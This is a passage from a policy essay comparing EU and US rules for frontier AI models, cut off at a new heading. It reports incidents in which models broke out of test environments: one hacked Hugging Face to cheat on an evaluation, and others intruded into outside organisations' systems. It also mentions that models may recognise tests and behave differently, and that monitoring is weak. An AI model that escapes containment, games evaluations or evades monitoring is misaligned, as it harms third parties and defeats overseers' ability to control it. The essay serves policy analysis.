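In the last row, a larger loss doesn't strengthen the case for delay, because the delay makes the catastrophe no less likely. For those who regard extinction as infinitely bad, the 100 units of benefit are irrelevant, and all that matters is whether the delay lowers or raises the total risk. Taleb and colleagues warn that measures against one threat of ruin can create another, so they prefer stopping a dangerous activity to adding a new intervention. But if only one developer stops, the activity continues without the developer that was willing to stop. A delay that binds all the leading developers would create much less of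 this risk than one that binds only some.

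## Are Europe's rules for frontier models stricter than America's?

Neither the EU nor the United States makes developers wait for official permission before they release a frontier model. Both require the largest developers to study the dangers of their models, write down how they will manage those dangers, and report serious accidents. These requirements are closer to registration under REACH, where companies document their own products, than to the approval system for GM crops. The EU sets them in a single law, the AI Act. The United States has no binding federal law on frontier safety, so its compulsory rules come from the states, chiefly California, New York and Illinois.

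### The European duties

The AI Act sorts general-purpose models by training compute, the number of calculations used to train them. The thresholds here come from *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of frontier rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The developer of a model trained with at least 10^23 calculations has basic duties, such as documenting the model and adopting a copyright policy. A model trained with at least 10^25, or ten million billion billion, counts as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, which means a risk of large-scale harm. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, can also put a model below this threshold in that category.

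Developers of models with systemic risk have four further duties under Article 55, whose wording appears in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and protect the model against cyberattack. An explanatory passage in the Act, the European Commission's *Recital 114*, adds that developers should evaluate a model particularly before its first release. The company's own staff can do the testing.

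The Act leaves the details to a voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories commit to a safety framework that sets out which risks the company looks for, how much risk it accepts and what it does when a model exceeds that level. They also agree to use outside evaluators in most cases and to report incidents by fixed deadlines. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the four duties.

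The European Commission can demand documents and access to a model. Under *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act, it can also request that a developer reduce a risk, restrict the model's sale, or withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

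### The rules that Europe postponed

In July 2026 the EU postponed a large part of the AI Act, but not the duties on frontier models. The amending law, the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review. It delayed the rules on "high-risk" systems, a category based on what a system is for rather than how capable it is. Software that ranks job applicants or assesses loan applications counts as high-risk, even if it uses a small model.

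The omnibus delayed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery. The omnibus also added a ban, from December 2026, on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The high-risk rules are separate from the Act's rules for frontier models, so the omnibus doesn't show that Europe has abandoned strict AI rules, and the high-risk rules don't show that it is strict about frontier models.

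### Three state laws

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue of at least $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state, and give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns. The law took effect in January 2026, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) from the news site The Paypers.

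New York's RAISE Act is almost identical, as the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* notes. The state has opened registration for developers, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day and goes further. From 2028 it will require large developers to have an independent audit every year, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

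The EU's threshold for training compute is a tenth of California's and has no revenue test, so the EU's rules cover more models. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10^26 operations and about 15 between 10^25 and 10^26, according to CSIS. By that count, the EU's rules cover about 18 models and California's cover three. Both numbers are surely too low, because developers rarely publish their training compute and Epoch can estimate it only for some models.

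The EU also covers more kinds of harm. The state laws deal with catastrophes, which they define as events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. They focus on biological and other weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes that a model commits with little human control, and loss of control over the model. The European Code adds large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

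### The federal government

The Trump administration has mostly tried to stop states from regulating AI, but it became more cautious in 2026. In April Anthropic restricted its model Mythos to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, then said that the government was studying an order under which future models would reach the public only "after they've been proven safe", which would have been the strong form of precaution.

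The White House's June order was much milder. It created a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to a model before release. Officials had until 1 August to publish the details, according to Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom*. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation already had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and has since added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Any of these companies could legally refuse to give the government access to its next model.

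Attempts to override the state laws have not succeeded. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and dropped it. That December President Trump ordered a task force to challenge such laws in court, though many legal experts think that only Congress can override them. In June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed overriding the state laws for three years. Their draft would have written much of the states' approach into federal law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

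Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the new members to want heavy regulation but points out that any bill must survive a presidential veto. The state laws remain in force for now.

### Seven duties, scored

The table compares the strictest rule on each side, using the same scoring as the study of 100 risks. A score of +1 means Europe is stricter, and −1 means the United States is. The table includes every law enacted by early December 2026, even if its duties take effect later.

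| Duty | Europe | United States | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | In the Code, for more models and risks | Compulsory to publish and follow | 0 |
| Pre-release assessment | Developer must evaluate the model and reduce risks | Developer must describe its methods and follow them | +1 |
| Incident deadline | 2 to 15 days | 72 hours, or 24 in imminent danger (New York) | −1 |
| Audit | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | Annual independent audit from 2028 (Illinois) | −1 |
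| Whistleblowers | General EU directive | Specific protections (California) | 0 |
| Penalties | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Up to $1 million per violation (California) | +1 |
| Power to restrict a model | Commission can request withdrawal or recall | None in the state laws | +1 |

Europe and America tie on safety frameworks because each is stricter in a different way. California's law requires companies to publish one, while in Europe the framework is part of a voluntary Code. But a European framework has to cover manipulation and other risks that an American one can omit.

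Europe is stricter about assessing models before release. The AI Act requires developers to test their models to the current state of the art and to reduce the risks they find. According to CSIS, the American bills have moved toward "narrower disclosure requirements rather than substantive obligations". A developer with a weak framework can comply with California's law by publishing the framework and following it, but a weak evaluation breaks the European rule, at least on paper.

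The United States is stricter on reporting deadlines. If a model causes a death, signatories of the European Code have ten days to report it, while New York allows three. The European limit for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days. Europe's deadline is shorter only when a model disrupts critical infrastructure, which companies must report within two days. But the European rules cover more kinds of incident, including damage to property or the environment well short of a catastrophe.

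The audit row compares two different things. An auditor in Illinois will check whether the company follows its own rules, and can face penalties for doing the job badly. Under the European Code, an outside evaluator tests the model, but a developer can skip this if the model resembles one already considered safe or if the developer can't find qualified experts. The Act doesn't require outside evaluators. Illinois scores as stricter because its audit requirement is part of the law and has no such exceptions. Legislators in California and New York removed similar requirements from their bills after companies objected.

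Neither Europe nor America is clearly stricter on whistleblower protection. California's law is more specific, but the EU has a strict general directive that also protects employees of AI companies. New York removed whistleblower protections from the RAISE Act, although the state's other laws may already provide some.

Europe's maximum fines are much higher than California's. Any company with enough revenue to fall under the American laws faces a maximum of about €15 million or more in Europe, against $1 million per violation in California. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the European maximum is several hundred times California's maximum for a single violation.

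The last row is the least certain. An early version of the RAISE Act would have forbidden developers to release models that pose too high a risk, but New York removed that provision. The federal government, however, used export controls on 12 June 2026 to bar people who are not US citizens from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. So Washington has restricted a frontier model, while the Commission has only the power to do so. But export controls keep technology away from foreigners and would not protect Americans from a dangerous model that an American company released at home.

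### How the total depends on what counts

Europe scores one point higher than America in the table above, out of a possible seven. The total depends heavily on which American rules are counted.

| Duty | All enacted laws | In force in early December 2026 | Federal law only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Pre-release assessment | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Incident deadline | −1 | 0 | +1 |
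| Audit | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Whistleblowers | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Penalties | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Power to restrict | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Total | +1 | +4 | +7 |

In early December 2026 only California's law was in force. It normally gives developers 15 days to report an incident, but 24 hours if there is imminent danger, so its deadline is longer than the European Code's for some incidents and shorter for others. It requires developers only to disclose whether they use outside evaluators, so Europe is stricter on audits. If nothing else changes, the total will fall to +3 when New York's deadline takes effect in January 2027, and to +1 when Illinois's audits begin in 2028.

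The last column compares Brussels with Washington, as Vogel did. Europe gets the highest possible score because no federal law imposes any of these duties. That describes Congress accurately but is misleading about American companies. A developer that sells its models across the country has to obey California, New York and Illinois at the same time, so combining the strictest state rules gives a fair picture of its duties. Sweden's CFC ban, by contrast, did not limit sales in Italy.

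Like the study of 100 risks, the table weights every row equally, though a power to recall a model surely matters more than a few days' difference in a deadline. The choice of rows also affects the score. A row for scope would add a point for Europe, since the EU covers more models and more harms. Europe's lead is therefore fairly secure for rules already in force, but across all enacted rules it is so small that one debatable judgement could erase it.

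### Who acted first?

The EU enacted its rules before California did, so it acted first by the dating method used in the 100-risk study. Companies also had to obey the EU's rules sooner, but California's officials could punish violations earlier.

| Milestone | EU | California | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law adopted | June 2024 | September 2025 | EU, by 15 months |
| Duties begin | August 2025 | January 2026 | EU, by 5 months |
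| Authorities can impose fines | August 2026 | January 2026 | California, by 7 months |

The AI Act's duties on frontier models became legally binding in August 2025, but the AI Office had no power to enforce them for the first year. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). So during the first seven months of 2026, the EU's law was broader than California's, but only California's was enforceable.

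Starting the comparison earlier would put the United States ahead again. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report their safety test results to the government. The state laws took their threshold from this order, which also influenced the negotiators of the AI Act. Trump revoked it in January 2025. A yearly score would therefore have moved from an American lead to a European one within two years, and the 2026 result would depend on whether the coder looked at legal texts or regulators' powers.

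### Enforcement in Europe

The AI Office had more than 140 employees in mid-2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave these figures in reply to a member of the European Parliament (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure for the unit that evaluates models. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Even with these hires, a few dozen specialists would be checking the work of companies with thousands of engineers. They can draw on a panel of 60 independent experts and on complaints from the public and AI company employees.

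The Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and to use its formal powers if these fail. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

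The first hard case was already under way. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Days later Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three outside organisations during tests. According to Euronext, Commission officials said both companies had told them about the incidents before they became public.

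The companies also handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Virkkunen did not name the companies, but said in October that the Office was asking developers about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

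Whether the Act covers these incidents is in dispute. It exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so some lawyers conclude that the Commission can't act against an escape from a laboratory. MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and legal experts are asking whether the law needs an update. But Article 55 requires developers to address systemic risks that may come from a model's "development" as well as from its sale or use. The Commission could argue that the developer of a model already on the market owes this duty for risks that arise in its own tests. No court has yet ruled on the question.

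By late November the Commission had only asked questions. In an open letter that month, the Future Society and other campaign groups urged EU leaders to support the remaining steps, from model evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also warned that the strictest duties rely on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check them. The same weakness let companies file poor safety data under REACH for years.

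### The same breach under California's law

A company could probably have kept the Hugging Face breach quiet more easily in California than in the EU. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A breach that hurts nobody can still qualify if the model deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute at length whether a breach meets that test. In the EU, the Code lists serious cybersecurity breaches among the incidents to report within five days, if the Act applies.

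But California has one advantage in such cases because SB 53 expressly covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they manage catastrophic risks from such use, including the risk that a model evades human oversight, and must regularly send summaries of their assessments of these risks to the state.

Enforcement is harder to compare. California keeps incident reports confidential, and its emergency services office will publish its first anonymised summary in 2027. Until then, outsiders will know much more about what the AI Office has asked companies than about how California has used its powers.

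### Convergence or divergence?

Researchers who compare the rules find that they are becoming more alike in how they govern a model. CSIS found four elements in all nine frameworks it studied: a safety framework, its publication, an assessment of risks, and measures to reduce them. The nine included voluntary commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024 and a proposal by Anthropic, so the industry had already accepted these shared elements. The frameworks differ much more in which models and harms they cover, and the EU goes further in its coverage than any American state.

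CSIS doubts that Europe exported its rules. The same people and companies worked on both sides of the Atlantic at about the same time. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, supported an earlier California bill and then led a group that drafted part of the European Code. The Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani helped write both the Code and the report that guided California's law. The similarity between the rules is therefore weak evidence that Europeans and Americans independently arrived at the same level of caution.

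In *A question of style?*, Harcourt, Radaelli and Trein (2026) find that the EU and American approaches diverge. In their account, the EU tries to anticipate risks with one comprehensive set of rules, which makes it hard for the EU to learn and adapt, while American legislators act state by state or sector by sector once a specific risk is clearly present. Harcourt and colleagues conclude that the American approach is stricter in practice because it is easier to enforce.

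Harcourt and colleagues' conclusion concerns AI regulation as a whole, including matters such as human rights, so it may not hold for frontier models. The evidence on frontier models is mixed so far. California could impose fines seven months before the EU could, which supports their conclusion. But California's maximum fine is small for a large developer, and the EU's AI Office was sending formal requests to developers within weeks of receiving its powers. CSIS and Harcourt and colleagues can both be right, since CSIS compares what the rules demand and Harcourt and colleagues compare how well they work.

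SB 1047, the California bill that Bengio supported, is also evidence against the idea that Americans are less cautious by nature. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and companies that rent out computing clusters to check who their customers were. European negotiators never seriously considered either duty for the AI Act, and experts told CSIS that even strong European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome. Several EU governments had been reluctant to regulate frontier developers at all. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, the same month the AI Act entered into force. Newsom vetoed it in September, partly because it covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security.

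## What precautionary rules for frontier models could achieve

A precaution that works for a chemical sold for forty years may have no effect on an AI model that its developer replaces every few months. Frontier models differ from chemicals and GM crops in five ways that matter to regulators.

| | Chemicals | GM crops | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | Thousands of firms, with 21,601 substances on the REACH register by 2018 | A few large seed companies | A few developers, with about 18 models over the EU's compute threshold in May 2026 |
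| Testability | Standard tests for many hazards, though cancers take decades to appear | Feeding studies and field trials, though ecological effects appear slowly | Tests of particular skills, which set no upper limit on what a model can do |
| Reversibility | Sales can stop, but persistent chemicals stay in the environment | Farmers can change seed every year, but genes may spread to wild relatives | A developer can switch off a model it hosts, but not copies that others have downloaded |
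| Speed of change | The same molecule for decades | The same two main traits since 1996 | A new model every few months |
| Crossing borders | By ship and parcel, so inspectors can take samples | By ship, and laboratories can detect foreign genes but not small edits | Over the internet, with nothing for customs to inspect |

Frontier models are easier to supervise because few companies make them. The AI Office could read every safety document it receives, so it could much more easily catch weak data of the kind that companies filed under REACH.

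REACH's procedures would be too slow for frontier models. The EU took nearly 12 years after listing DEHP to restrict it in imported goods, whereas Anthropic replaced its model Mythos 5 within three months. A regulator that judged models one at a time would usually rule on models their developers had already retired. Rules therefore have to bind the developer and its procedures, whatever model it is working on.

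Deadlock in Brussels kept GM crops out of the fields, but it lets frontier models onto the market, because a model can be sold unless someone intervenes.

### Publishing a safety framework

A published framework reduces risk only if other people react to it. In it, a company states what it will do if a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, so employees, journalists and regulators can see when it does something else. Because the company expects them to notice, it takes a precaution it would otherwise have skipped.

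A weakness of these rules is that companies largely choose their own promises. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' public claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to confirm or refute, and that no company's claims cover all the important questions. Cotra works at METR, a research group that evaluates models for developers, so she has an interest in more outside investigation, but the companies' documents partly support her. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports the campaigner Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's compliance framework has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Calvin also objects that Anthropic's safety policy no longer commits it to slow down or stop unilaterally when it can't give enough assurance. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends both documents as necessary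 for flexibility.

A law that punishes companies for breaking their promises, as California's does, can encourage them to promise little, because that is the safest way to comply. The European Code leaves them less room to do so.

Publication can also help without enforcement. According to Cotra, researchers at rival companies read each other's reports to learn how to train and monitor models, but the reports rarely give enough detail for others to copy a method. A rule that required more detail could spread good methods.

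### Testing before release

Testing reduces risk if it reveals a dangerous ability and the developer then adds safeguards or holds the model back. Anthropic did this with Mythos, although no law required it to. A legal duty to test matters most for developers that would otherwise skip the tests or ignore the results.

Tests can reveal a model's abilities but rarely their limits. In a pre-release evaluation of Mythos 5, METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and METR could not set an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. Toxicologists can raise a dose until harm appears, but model testers have no equivalent way to test a model at its full ability.

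Outside testers also depend on the developer. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and relied mainly on what Anthropic told it: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could review and edit the published summary. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this as a limitation of its own assessment, because models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

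Testing models can also cause harm. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left the internet connected, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. In nine of 43 runs it went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in its tests. A law that requires more tests of dangerous abilities should therefore also set standards for test environments.

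Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp has worked with the EU and British governments, told Axios that European researchers start from a particular threat, such as a biological weapon. They use historical data to estimate what an attacker could do without a model, then measure how much a model adds. The result is more informative than a general score, but the method can miss dangers nobody thought of.

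### Reporting incidents

An incident report lets a regulator warn other developers before they make the same mistake. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which guided California's law, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommend reporting because even perfectly designed safety policies can't prevent every serious harm. They also expect incident reports to show where existing agencies could already act and where new powers are needed.

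But a company can report only what it has noticed. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 test records and found three cases in which its models had got into other organisations' systems. The search missed some relevant records, and in August the work of collecting records to share with METR led the company to a fourth case, which had happened in January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that the company then searched 481 million records and found no others of similar severity. A reporting deadline of a few days is little use when a company takes seven months to discover the event.

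All four intrusions happened in tests built by the same outside partner, which had left the internet connected by mistake. Other developers could easily hire the same firm or make the same error, so they need this kind of information from a reporting system.

### What Brussels knew about Hugging Face

OpenAI told the Commission about the July intrusion into Hugging Face before the public found out. The AI Office could not yet compel answers, so it relied at first on what the company chose to hand over. The public got its first detailed accounts on 26 August, when OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

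The European Commission heard about the intrusion early, but in November, four months later, it was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been.

It is unclear how much the AI Act contributed to the early warning. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that OpenAI had to report the incident, but that future ones may fall outside the Act. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required even this report. One of the two models that broke out was OpenAI's flagship, so the Act could apply. It would be harder to apply the Act to a breakout by a model that no customer had ever used.

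OpenAI also filed no formal report on a later incident, known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company, but the law does not make clear how severe an incident must be before a developer has to report it. As long as that is vague, developers largely decide which incidents to report formally.

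The Hugging Face incident is not a fair test of whether enforced rules prevent accidents, because nobody could yet fine a company for neglecting its duties.

### What an outside reviewer can establish

Outside reviewers can catch errors that a company has a motive to overlook. METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best evidence of how well this works.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the company's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate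 for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that the public version left out, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

The three reviewers could judge whether the evidence supported the conclusion and compare the public version with the private one. However, they could not establish a firm upper limit on the risk, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

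METR had much more access than in October for two reviews, published in November, of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In the companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so readers could check less of METR's reasoning than in October.

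An earlier review, of Anthropic's February report, followed the same pattern. METR (2026) accepted that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic's evidence did not show this. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion partly because its own tests, run after release, had shown that the model couldn't do the research in question.

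In all of these reviews, METR found the risk low, but in October the main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to do great harm. That reason weakens as models become more capable, and reviewers were least convinced by the safeguards that would have to replace it. A rule on outside access would help most if it gave reviewers time to examine those safeguards before they are needed.

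The law could also change who decides which evaluation results are published. METR can publish only what the company allows. The AI Office can demand documents and access to models, but it must protect trade secrets, so the public might learn even less from it. Cotra argues that when readers can't see the evidence, they can't tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one. A law could let companies withhold specific technical details while requiring reviewers to publish their conclusions and list what was left out.

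### Ordering a delay or a withdrawal

An order to withdraw a model is the most direct tool, because users lose access as soon as the developer complies. The mere threat of one can also make companies more careful. The AI Act leads up to it in stages, starting with requests for information, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

That sequence suits a slow-moving risk because it avoids false alarms. It suits frontier models less well, because the developer can release a model while the Office is still gathering facts and may have replaced it by the time officials are ready to act. An emergency procedure for hazards that a test has already demonstrated would fix some of this. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* reports that American lawmakers have proposed a different remedy, a "kill switch"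 that would let developers suspend or shut down a model if it poses a severe risk.

Companies can also delay on their own. Cotra reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed part of their training to improve safety after the summer's incidents. A public order could go further by binding every developer at once, so that the careful ones don't fall behind the others. The EU can do this only for models sold in Europe.

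### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can use a model for its own research for months without selling it. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the most capable model covered in Anthropic's August report was for internal use only. The report rates catastrophic harm from customers' use of a misaligned model as unlikely compared with harm from use within the company. Anthropic's staff give models access to the company's own code and computers, and customers don't have that access.

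Most of the European tools, including the AI Office's power to recall a model, apply only to models that have been put on the market. An explanatory passage in the Act excludes models used purely for internal processes, unless they are essential to a service for others or affect people's rights in the EU. California's law covers internal use, but the state learns about the risk mainly from the developer's own account.

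Outside access is more promising here. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four companies took part voluntarily, so nothing obliges them to let METR in again. A stricter release rule with no rule for internal use could backfire, because developers would keep their best models inside for longer, where fewer people can examine them.

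### Open weights that people have already downloaded

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. When a developer publishes the weights, thousands of people may copy them within days. The EU could then order the developer to stop offering them, and could press websites and European businesses to stop using them, but it could not recall the copies people had already downloaded. Users can also remove a model's safeguards with a little extra training.

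Testing before release is the only tool that can prevent misuse of open weights. This is the strongest case for an ex ante rule, and it is also a reason to require stricter tests before a developer publishes a model's weights than before it sells access to the same model.

OpenAI and Anthropic have asked the American government to treat highly capable open and closed models equally, according to Axios. Both earn their money mainly from closed models, so strict rules for open ones would suit them. Equal treatment would also overlook the fact that a developer can withdraw a closed model but cannot recall published weights. But strict European tests would not stop a foreign developer from publishing weights elsewhere, and Europeans could still download them. If open models trail closed ones by some months, it may be more useful to find out what the closed models can do and use those months to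 prepare defences.

### Models withheld from Europe

The AI Act's duties apply when a developer puts a model on the European market. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release a forthcoming model in the EU because European regulation was too unpredictable, though its dispute with regulators was mainly about personal data. The American government can also keep a model away from Europeans, as it did with export controls in June 2026.

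Withholding a model from Europe protects Europeans from harms that come from using it, such as manipulation or bad advice, but does little to protect them from a pathogen designed in another country or an attack on a European hospital from abroad. Europe would then bear much of the risk without any say over the model. Withholding does little against accidents either, because a model that escapes from a laboratory in California can reach a server in Frankfurt whether or not its maker sells anything in Europe.

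The threat to withhold models also weakens the regulator, because the Commission may hesitate to order the most important measures if it expects a developer to leave. The threat is more credible when the developer earns little in Europe compared with the cost of complying.

### A fixed threshold and better algorithms

Both the EU and the American states use training compute to decide which models to cover. As developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute, a fixed threshold covers less of the danger. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of capability halves every year. A model trained with 1.6 × 10^26 operations this year would exceed both California's threshold of 10^26 and the EU's of 10^25. An equally capable model would fall below California's threshold after a year and below the EU's after a little over four years. If the compute needed fell tenfold each year,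 such a model would fall below the EU's threshold after a little over one year.

The threshold can also cover too many models. As chips get cheaper, more companies will train models above 10^25 operations, including some well behind the frontier, and the regulator's small staff will have to spend time on them. REACH's tonnage bands are a better proxy, because a thousand tonnes of a chemical means about as much exposure today as in 2007.

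Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, points to another gap in the thresholds. Developers can improve results by letting a model reason for longer when it answers a question, and that compute is not part of training. He expected initial training runs to grow more slowly, which would make the thresholds obsolete sooner.

The Commission can classify models below the threshold, a remedy that California's law lacks. But Caputo observes that this works only while regulators can keep track of a few leading developers. That is still possible in 2026, but it would not be if dozens of smaller firms could train models as capable as today's best. Bommasani and colleagues recommend procedures for changing the threshold, and for replacing compute with another measure if necessary. The number of users is one candidate, but it would miss a dangerous model with only a few malicious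 users.

### Will European rules spread to other markets?

If foreign companies or governments adopted Europe's rules, several of these gaps would narrow. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect in 2012. It needs no treaty, because a company that wants to sell in Europe may find it cheaper to follow the European rule everywhere than to make two versions of its product. She argues this happens when the market is large, the regulator is able and willing to enforce strict rules, customers can't easily move elsewhere, and making separate versions of the product is expensive.

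Some precautions for frontier models are hard to limit to one region. A developer trains one model for the whole world, so if it tests the model thoroughly or protects the weights from theft to comply with European rules, Americans and Indians benefit too. The same is true of a safety framework that governs the whole company. This is an argument for the European rules even if no other country copies them.

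Developers can easily vary the rest of the product by country. They can change a model's settings, leave out a feature or not launch there at all, far more cheaply than a car maker can redesign an exhaust. European rules on GM crops led some African governments to ban them for fear of losing exports, but American farmers kept planting them. The Commission has so far failed to persuade President Trump to support common rules. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that the Commission is trying again through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, in the hope that the Democrats' victory in Congress will help. The Commission would need this diplomacy less if it expected the market to spread the rules.

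Whether duties that apply to the whole model spread beyond Europe also depends on enforcement, because a company won't change its worldwide procedures for a rule that nobody checks. Several large developers had already accepted the main duties before the law required them, so the most likely effect of the EU's rules outside Europe is to stop companies from abandoning precautions when competition gets fiercer. That would be useful but hard to observe.

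### Building capacity before setting limits

Some experts want governments to learn how to judge frontier models before they impose strict limits. Cotra thinks it is too early to discuss verifying companies' compliance, because nobody yet agrees on how to measure the risk of losing control. She wants far more evidence first, and then shared technical standards enforced across the industry, including internationally. Without knowing how to judge models, officials may restrict harmless ones and miss dangerous ones, and companies can learn to pass a bad test.

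Governments also struggle to keep the people they need. Canal told Axios that British officials he was working with had several times quit at short notice to join OpenAI. The AI Office will have about four specialists for each model over the threshold, which could be enough to read documents but probably not to repeat the tests.

One argument against waiting is that regulators rarely develop capacity without legal powers. Before 2016 the American EPA needed evidence of risk before it could order a test, so for decades it learned little about most chemicals. If AI companies can refuse access to their models, officials won't be able to practise evaluating them. Waiting also risks models becoming able to cause a catastrophe before the regulator is ready, and METR's reviews offer little reassurance about what happens once they can.

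Much of this disagreement goes away if governments treat information and limits separately. A duty to provide documents and access does little harm if it turns out to be unnecessary, and it helps officials learn what they need to know to set good limits. Orders to delay or withdraw a model can do much more harm when they are wrong, so it makes sense to reserve them for hazards a test can demonstrate. Illinois took a similar approach when it passed its audit requirement in 2026 but postponed it to 2028, which gives auditors time to learn the work. REACH also phased in its deadlines, but the EU did not raise the share of dossiers that ECHA must check until two years after the last deadline.

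## What precautionary rules for frontier models would cost

Precautionary rules for frontier models can require developers to spend money on compliance, delay users' access to new models, keep small firms out of the market, and stay in force after the reasons for them have gone. Compliance spending is the easiest of these effects to measure, and it is probably small under current rules.

### Staff, tests and paperwork

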